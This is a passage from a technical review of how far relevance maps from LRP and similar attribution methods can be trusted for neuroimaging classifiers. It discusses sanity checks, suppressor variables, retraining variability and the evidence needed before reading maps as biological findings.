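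We don't know whether the real network behaves like this, and the maps cannot show whether it does. A direct test would be to replace the ventricles in a patient's scan with those from a healthy person's scan and measure the change in estimated age. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a similar technique by Nigri and colleagues, who swapped patches between aligned scans instead of blanking them out.

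The benchmark also casts doubt on the ventricle findings in other brain-age studies. LRP did disproportionately well when the target was a large, high-contrast structure, such as the lateral ventricles or the brain stem, and Siegel and colleagues suspect that it also assigns high relevance to these structures when the target is elsewhere. If so, high relevance in the ventricles is weak evidence that a network relies on them. Hofmann and colleagues, who found strong relevance there, used the same combination of epsilon and positive-only rules as one of the benchmark's versions of LRP.

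A bias towards high-contrast regions could also explain why Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found the right lateral ventricle ranked first even among adults aged 18 to 35, whose ventricles have had little time to enlarge with age. Brain-age networks probably do use the ventricles, since they grow with age, but LRP's ranking gives little idea of how much the networks rely on them.

### How the positive-only rule can lose the network's decision

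*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had already given a mathematical reason to distrust some LRP maps. At each layer, the positive-only rule divides relevance into shares that are all zero or positive. Repeating this division mixes the relevance, so the result depends less and less on where the relevance started.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, left and right. The left neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the left neuron in the layer below and 30 per cent to the right one. The right neuron passes 40 per cent to the left and 60 per cent to the right. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, 70 per cent of it is on the left after one layer. If it all starts at the right neuron, 40 per cent is on the left. After two layers these shares are 61 and 52 per cent, and after four they are 57.5 and 56.7 per cent. By then the explanation is nearly the same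 whichever neuron it started from, even though the two neurons could stand for different classes.

In general, one can write the shares in each layer as a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches the form C = cγᵀ, apart from certain special cases. For any starting relevance v, the result is then

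Cv = (γᵀv) · c

The term in brackets is a single number, so the starting relevance can change only the strength of the map and not its pattern, c. With negative shares, the pattern can still depend on the starting relevance. Suppose that in each layer the first neuron passes 200 per cent of its relevance to the left and −100 per cent to the right, while the second passes −100 per cent to the left and 200 per cent to the right. After one layer, the left side has 200 per cent if the relevance started at the first neuron and −100 per cent if it started at the second. After two layers, it has 500 or −400 per cent. The two explanations become more different, but the growing numbers may also explain why maps with strong negative relevance tend to be noisy.

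Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the effect goes in them. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers and propagated both down to the input. With most rules, including the common setting α = 2, β = 1, but not the basic rule or DeepLIFT, the two results had almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same pattern). With the positive-only rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the same numbers as in Böhle and colleagues' Alzheimer's network.

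In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same, although one should show the evidence for the cat and the other for the dog. Sixt and colleagues think few people had noticed the problem partly because most test photographs contain only one main object.

They consider it less serious for Alzheimer's disease, because simple local features can be enough to recognise the disease and a scan does not contain a competing object. But if the later layers hardly affect a map, the map may show where the network detects potentially useful features without showing how it weighs them. Two patients' maps could then differ because their anatomy differs, even if the network based both diagnoses on the same part of the brain.

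### Replacing learned weights with random ones

Two simple tests can detect a map that does not depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot be describing what the original network learned.

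The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had exaggerated the failure by keeping the maps unchanged even when early layers were random, but guided backpropagation still failed in their corrected tests. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that looked much like some of the explanations.

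Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which is nearly equivalent to LRP's epsilon rule, but not LRP itself. The gradient-times-input maps kept the visible shape of a bird after they randomized several blocks of layers. Only the signs changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. So the location of the colour in epsilon-rule maps may mostly reflect the input, and the evidence about the network is largely in the sign, shown as red or blue. Many researchers take absolute values before averaging, which removes that evidence.

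Sixt and colleagues applied the same test to more methods and found that maps made with the positive-only rule stayed almost the same even when convolutional layers had random weights. Anders and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test by comparing trained and untrained video networks. LRP divided relevance among the frames differently after training, so its maps depend at least partly on the weights.

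### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom had helped to invent or develop LRP, defended it against these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accepted that an explanation should change when the network changes, but rejected the idea that a bigger change means a better explanation.

One of their objections is that noise gets an excellent score. The usual measure of similarity between maps A and B contains the factor

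(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated random maps have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test counts them as very different. A method that returned new random numbers each time would do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

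They also argue that a correct map should partly survive the test. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay important. By their formula, if each of ten signals is at least ten times as strong as any of ten others, random weights give the weaker group only about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger group. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a correct map should have stayed similar.

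Binder and colleagues ran a perturbation test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the most relevant regions with blurred copies. Several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though gradient methods had done better in the randomisation test. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass it.

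The argument against ranking is convincing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also argued, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the check.

The reply does not resolve the problem of the cat and the dog. In that test, Sixt and colleagues changed no weights and got almost the same map when they asked the same network about two classes. A perturbation test on photographs with one main object cannot detect this fault either, because blurring the object lowers the score even if the map would have highlighted it for any class. Guided backpropagation did well in the same perturbation test, although its maps hardly depend on the later layers. The LRP maps in Binder and colleagues' randomisation examples also combined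 several rules, so their defence applies less to the positive-only rule on its own.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that relevance maps show the information in the input that the network uses to decide, rather than a score for each input. If that is right, such a map can't support the claim that the hippocampus supplied a certain share of a diagnosis.

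### Which rules did the case studies use?

LRP's developers recommend using different rules in different layers because the epsilon rule near the output keeps the signs that distinguish one class from another, while rules that favour positive contributions reduce noise in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues tried this, it helped only in some networks. In VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers, the maps began to respond to the later layers, though mainly by becoming stronger or weaker in different parts of the picture. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the problem remained. The contrastive version of LRP, which Fan and colleagues used on video, does not remove the underlying convergence either.

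ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 each have a single fully connected layer, so Siegel and colleagues tested mixed rules where they are likely to help least. This limits how far the UK Biobank results apply to older studies. The false positive rates might be lower in smaller networks with more fully connected layers, such as those in several of the case studies.

| Rules | Studies |
|---|---|
| Positive-only | Böhle and colleagues (most results) and Tinauer and colleagues, on Alzheimer's disease |
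| Positive-only in the hidden layers, as deep Taylor decomposition | Anders and colleagues, and Hiley and colleagues, on video |
| Epsilon near the output, positive-only in the convolutional layers | Hofmann and colleagues, on brain age |
| Epsilon | Arras and colleagues on newsgroups, Eitel and colleagues on multiple sclerosis, Thomas and colleagues on functional MRI, Ramedani and colleagues on dementia |

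The objection about later layers applies most directly to the studies in the first two rows. Böhle and colleagues also tried higher values of β, up to the equivalent of α = 2, β = 1, but that setting also converged in the tests by Sixt and colleagues. The objection largely doesn't apply to the studies in the last row, because the epsilon rule with a small stabiliser stays close to gradient times input. Their maps are noisier, and the signs of the relevance values matter more.

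### Training the same network again

Even a faithful explanation describes only one trained network. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, measured how much this affects the maps. They trained a network ten times with the same settings on the 969 Alzheimer's scans that Böhle and colleagues had used. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.74 per cent and ranged from 83.06 to 90.12.

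They made maps with four methods, averaged them over the correctly recognised patients and compared the ten runs. Some of the guided-backpropagation averages highlighted the hippocampus and others did not, and some heavily weighted the cerebellum. The other methods varied in similar ways. The table shows the average percentage of the ten highest-ranked brain regions that two runs shared. As before, density is the sum divided by the region's size, and gain is the patients' value divided by the controls'.

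| Method | Sum | Density | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6 | 80.6 | 68.6 |
| Occlusion | 84.6 | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| Gradient times input | 72.6 | 69.0 | 46.4 |

LRP was the most consistent method on all three measures. As in the earlier comparison of rules, the sum mostly picked out the largest regions, and gain varied most. With LRP, about two of the ten highest-gain regions changed between runs. This matters because Böhle and colleagues based their list of the most distinctive regions on the gain in a single network.

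Eitel and Ritter consider methods that give similar results across runs highly preferable. But a correct explanation should vary if the networks rely on different regions, and the networks' accuracies suggest that they were not all alike. A map can also be stable because it depends little on the later layers, so that differences training produces in those layers hardly show. Eitel and Ritter do not name their LRP rule, but it was probably not the basic one, because their results for LRP and gradient times input differ so much. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, came second for consistency on all three measures.

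Retraining a network also changed the maps from a method that does not use LRP, although the network's performance stayed the same. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* describes this study, in which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to grey matter that would make a network classify a patient as healthy. Because this method changes the scan and measures the network's response, the result suggests that the networks themselves had come to rely on different regions.

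Eitel and Ritter's figures describe averages over many patients, which hide much of the variation in individual maps, but a doctor would look at one patient's map from one network. Making that patient's map with all ten networks would show which highlighted regions recur, and removing those regions from the scan would show whether the networks' predictions depend on them.

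## What may one conclude from a high relevance score?

A doctor who sees the hippocampus highlighted in a relevance map can't conclude that this patient's hippocampus is diseased, even if the map describes exactly what the network computed. A network can rely heavily on an input that has no connection with the disease.

### Relevance on an input that tells nothing by itself

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show this. The signal is 1 in patients and −1 in healthy people. The first input records the signal plus some noise, and the second records only the noise:

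x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise

The noise is unrelated to the disease, so x2 alone is useless for diagnosis. But the classifier x1 − x2 removes the noise and is always right. Because the classifier is linear, the basic rule gives each input a relevance score equal to its value times its weight.

| Person | x1 | x2 | Output | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, noise 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
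| Patient, noise −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Healthy, noise 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Healthy, noise −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The two patients have the same signal and the same score. In the first patient's map, all the positive relevance falls on x1. In the second patient's map, it all falls on x2, and x1 appears to count against the diagnosis. Both maps correctly describe what the classifier added and subtracted, but it would be wrong to conclude that the second patient's disease is located in x2.

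Here x2 is a suppressor variable, like brain size in the UK Biobank benchmark. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the body. The marker's normal level differs between women and men, but the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier subtracts the normal level for the person's sex. Sex then gets relevance, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

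### From classifier weights to relevance maps

This argument is older than LRP. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, against researchers who read the weights of linear classifiers as maps of brain activity. They used the example x1 − x2, with the heartbeat as a possible source of noise.

In another of their examples, the channel that is uninformative by itself gets the larger weight. Two experimental conditions differ in the average of channel x1 but not of x2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Alone, x1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and x2 has 0.04. The best linear classifier, x1 + 2 · x2, reaches 0.92. The weight on x2 is double because its noise is much weaker than the noise it cancels in x1.

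Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models, which describe how brain processes produce the measurements, from backward models, which recover a process from the measurements. A classifier is a backward model, so its weights must both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and nobody can tell from a weight alone which it does. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

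For linear models, they derived a conversion. The "activation pattern" of a classifier with one output f(x) is, up to a common factor,

a_i = Cov(x_i, f(x))

The activation pattern measures how each input varies with the output. In the two-input example, the output equals the signal, which varies with x1 but not with x2, so the pattern is (1, 0). In simulations with 64 channels, the weights of three classifiers correlated with the true distribution of the signal at 0.44 to 0.76, while the activation patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. Forcing most weights to zero did not solve the problem, since an accurate classifier may need the suppressor. Brain researchers still convert weights to activation patterns, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

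*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extended the argument to explanation methods for neural networks. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list LRP and deep Taylor decomposition among the methods that assign relevance to suppressors. They write that, for a linear model, these methods reduce to the model's weights. LRP in fact reduces to the weights times the inputs, but it still assigns relevance to a suppressor whenever the suppressor's weight and value are both non-zero.

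Wilming and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal was in the top left and bottom left corners, and a strong distractor in the top left and top right. The average LRP maps for a linear classifier gave much more relevance to the top right corner, which had no signal, than to the bottom left, which had only signal and background noise.

They took absolute values before averaging, which partly explains this result. In the two-input example, the patients' average relevance is (1, 0), which correctly picks out x1, but the average of the absolute values is (2, 2). Averaging signed relevance within a class therefore gives some protection against highlighting the distractor in a linear model if the noise averages zero. It doesn't help with individual maps, and LRP also highlighted the distractor in the individual map that Wilming and colleagues show.

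The best maps of individual images came from PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that *Learning how to explain neural networks* introduced. Both estimate activation patterns from the training data and use them in the backward pass. But their maps of single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images. They avoided highlighting the suppressor mainly by describing the dataset, which doesn't help much if a doctor wants to know about one patient.

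### How often do suppressors mislead?

The examples prove that suppressors can dominate a map, but not that they usually do. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the earlier examples had weak signals and strong noise. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting patient's brain, divided them into two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked which channels had the largest weights.

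Channels without the signal rarely ranked among the top ten, except when the signal was weak. Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the right answer, also produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is hard to know whether this is true for a real dataset. They recommend using several measures together.

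Their study covers linear weights and one patient's background activity, so it provides little evidence about how often LRP maps of MRI scans mislead. The maps are likely to be misleading in early disease, because the changes are small compared with normal differences in age, head size and anatomy, and a good network has to correct for those differences.

### Is it enough to explain the model?

The natural reply is that LRP is meant to explain the model, not the disease. Böhle and colleagues write that each map indicates where their particular network detects evidence. By that standard, a relevance of (−1, 2) is correct for the second patient. A perturbation test would support it, since setting x2 to zero changes the output from 1 to −1.

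Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show mathematically that such tests give higher scores to explanations that highlight suppressors. They regard this as a weakness, and it is if the test is meant to reveal facts about the disease. But a test of what the model relies on should count a suppressor such as x2 as relevant.

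Even as a claim about the model alone, "relies on" can mean that the output changes when an input is edited or when the quantity it measures changes. If x2 measures the heartbeat, a stronger heartbeat raises x1 and x2 together and leaves the output the same, but editing x2 alone changes the output. The classifier relies on x2 so that its decisions do not depend on the heartbeat. An auditor who finds relevance on a person's sex faces the same ambiguity, because the model may be discriminating by sex or correcting for it.

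The reply correctly describes what LRP measures, but it doesn't justify the conclusions researchers draw from the maps. Böhle and colleagues also hope that maps will reveal unknown biomarkers, and they expect better classifiers to give maps closer to the true evidence. When there are suppressors, a better classifier can instead give a map further from that evidence. The perfect classifier in the example uses the suppressor x2, while a less accurate one that used only x1 would give x2 no relevance.

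In their 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement for explanations that people use to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments. Such an explanation should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and describe it as necessary but not sufficient.

The requirement is clearly not sufficient, because shortcuts meet it. The copyright tag was associated with horses, and the name "henry" with posts about space. It isn't always necessary either. Suppose people get a disease if and only if they have exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant independently. Half of the people with the first variant get the disease, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of the second variant, so neither is associated with the disease on its own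 and the requirement would reject both, although together they determine who gets it. The requirement is a useful warning against reading every highlighted region as a sign of disease, but applying it strictly could discard the interactions that researchers hope neural networks will find.

### What counts as zero

Under the basic rule, an input with a value of zero gets no relevance, so the result depends on where zero lies on the measurement scale. For example, a model might score Alzheimer's disease as 4 − v, where v is the volume of the hippocampus in cubic centimetres. For a patient with a volume of 2, the score is 2, the volume gets a relevance of −2, and the bias gets 4.

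If we instead record the volume as its difference from a healthy average of 3.5, d = v − 3.5, the same model becomes 0.5 − d. The patient's d is −1.5, so the score is still 2, but the relevance is now +1.5. The shrunken hippocampus was evidence against the disease and is now the main evidence for it, although the model makes the same prediction for everyone. The sign of a relevance score therefore means little unless the reader knows what an input of zero stands for.

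Fluid is nearly black in T1 scans, so relevance for a fluid-filled space should appear at its edges, as Hofmann and colleagues noted for perivascular spaces. High relevance in the tissue beside the ventricles may therefore mean that the network responded to large ventricles, and isn't evidence that the tissue is damaged. Similarly, a missing word has the value zero in a bag of words, so a relevance map cannot show that a classifier assigned a post to the space group partly because it contains no medical terms.

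### Totals, region size and averages

The conserved total is divided among all the voxels in a scan, so brain size affects the relevance of each voxel. Suppose a brain-age network gives two people the same estimate, 7.68 years above the reference age, but one brain has 1.0 million voxels and the other has 1.2 million. The average relevance per voxel is then one-sixth lower in the larger brain. Men have larger brains on average, so a study that compared relevance per voxel could find a sex difference that is absent from the age estimates.

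Hofmann and colleagues therefore used the sum for each region when they compared people in 2025. But sums have the drawbacks already seen in the Alzheimer's maps, so it helps to give each region's share of the total alongside its share of the brain's volume, as with the lesions in multiple sclerosis. (This works best when all relevance is positive, because positive and negative values can cancel in the total.)

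Averaging relevance maps over people can misrepresent the individuals. If half the patients have all their relevance in the temporal lobe and the other half have it all in the frontal lobe, the average map shows an even split that no patient has. A signed average can also hide an input that the model uses every time. In the two-input example, the average relevance of x2 is zero, yet no decision would be reliable without it. Publishing a representative set of individual maps would reveal both problems.

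### Where, but not what or how

As Böhle and colleagues warned, a relevance map doesn't show which property of a highlighted region the network used, or whether the region mattered only in combination with another.

Two models that combine their inputs differently can produce the same relevance scores. Suppose each model has two inputs, which are 1 if a region looks abnormal and 0 if it doesn't. The first model adds half a point for each abnormal region. The second computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 only if both regions are abnormal. For a patient with two abnormal regions, both models output 1. If LRP spreads the second model's bias of −1 equally over the inputs, the relevance is (0.5, 0.5) for both models. But if one region recovered, the first model's score would fall to 0.5 and the second's to 0. A doctor who concluded that half the evidence comes from each region would seriously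 misread the second model, though not the first.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest using newer forms of LRP to look for interactions between inputs or for concepts inside the network. Changing the regions one at a time and then together would also distinguish these two models, without a new explanation method.

### Agreement with the textbook

Hofmann and colleagues warn that reading relevance maps selectively invites confirmation bias. Someone who looks for familiar structures in a map may overlook unfamiliar ones, so the map seems to confirm what they already believed. Wilming and colleagues described the same risk for pathologists in 2023.

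Finding some familiar regions by chance is also easy. Suppose an atlas has 100 regions and earlier studies have linked 30 of them to a disease. Ten regions picked at random will include three of the 30 on average, and have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. For Alzheimer's disease, the list of plausible regions is long. Böhle and colleagues cite earlier findings for the medial temporal lobe and for frontal and parietal areas, so few results would have been surprising.

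Expectations can also affect how carefully researchers question a result. To reduce this risk, Hofmann and colleagues reported all regions, not just those they expected to matter. They interpreted the expected correlations between relevance and anatomy as signs of ageing. The correlation had the opposite sign for the thickness of one region and the volumes of four regions, and they attributed this to possible errors by the software that outlines the cortex. These correlations were weak, so the explanation is reasonable. But the same software also measured the regions that behaved as expected, and researchers would be less likely to notice errors there.

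Haufe and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that expectations can also lead an expert to reject a correct explanation, because the network has found a pattern nobody knew about. The best protection is to write down, before making any maps, which regions should be highlighted and which should not.

### Evidence for a claim about the model and about biology

Researchers often move from "the network highlights the hippocampus" to "the hippocampus is affected" in a single sentence. That inference depends on several intermediate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

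| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The network relies on the hippocampus | The trained network's predictions change when someone realistically alters the hippocampus |
| The hippocampus contains information about the diagnosis | Its measurements help to distinguish patients from controls in new data |
| This patient's hippocampus has shrunk | Its volume is low for the patient's age, sex and head size |
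| Damage there contributes to the symptoms | Studies over time, or of treatments that affect the damage |

For the first claim, a study should state the propagation rule for each layer, how it handled bias terms, which score it explained, how it scaled the inputs and whether it took absolute values. Without these details, readers cannot tell what a colour in the map means. The maps should also change when the researchers explain another class or randomise the network's weights. If the claim is about more than one network, the main findings should recur in networks trained from different random starts.

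The decisive test is to change the highlighted region in the original network's input and compare the effect on the output with the effect of changing other regions of the same size. The replacement should look natural, such as the same region from a healthy person of similar age. Removing the region and retraining the classifier, as Böhle and colleagues suggest, cannot replace this test because the retrained classifier is a different network.

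To support a claim about biology, researchers first need to measure the region itself. If its volume, thickness or iron content is not associated with the disease, the region may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with another region. Training one classifier on that region alone and another on both regions together would help distinguish these possibilities. If there is an association, researchers need to check that it holds in people from other hospitals and after adjusting for age, sex, head size and scanner, since a shortcut would also produce an association in the original data. A possible new biomarker would then also have to predict something the network was not trained on, such as later decline or tissue damage at autopsy.
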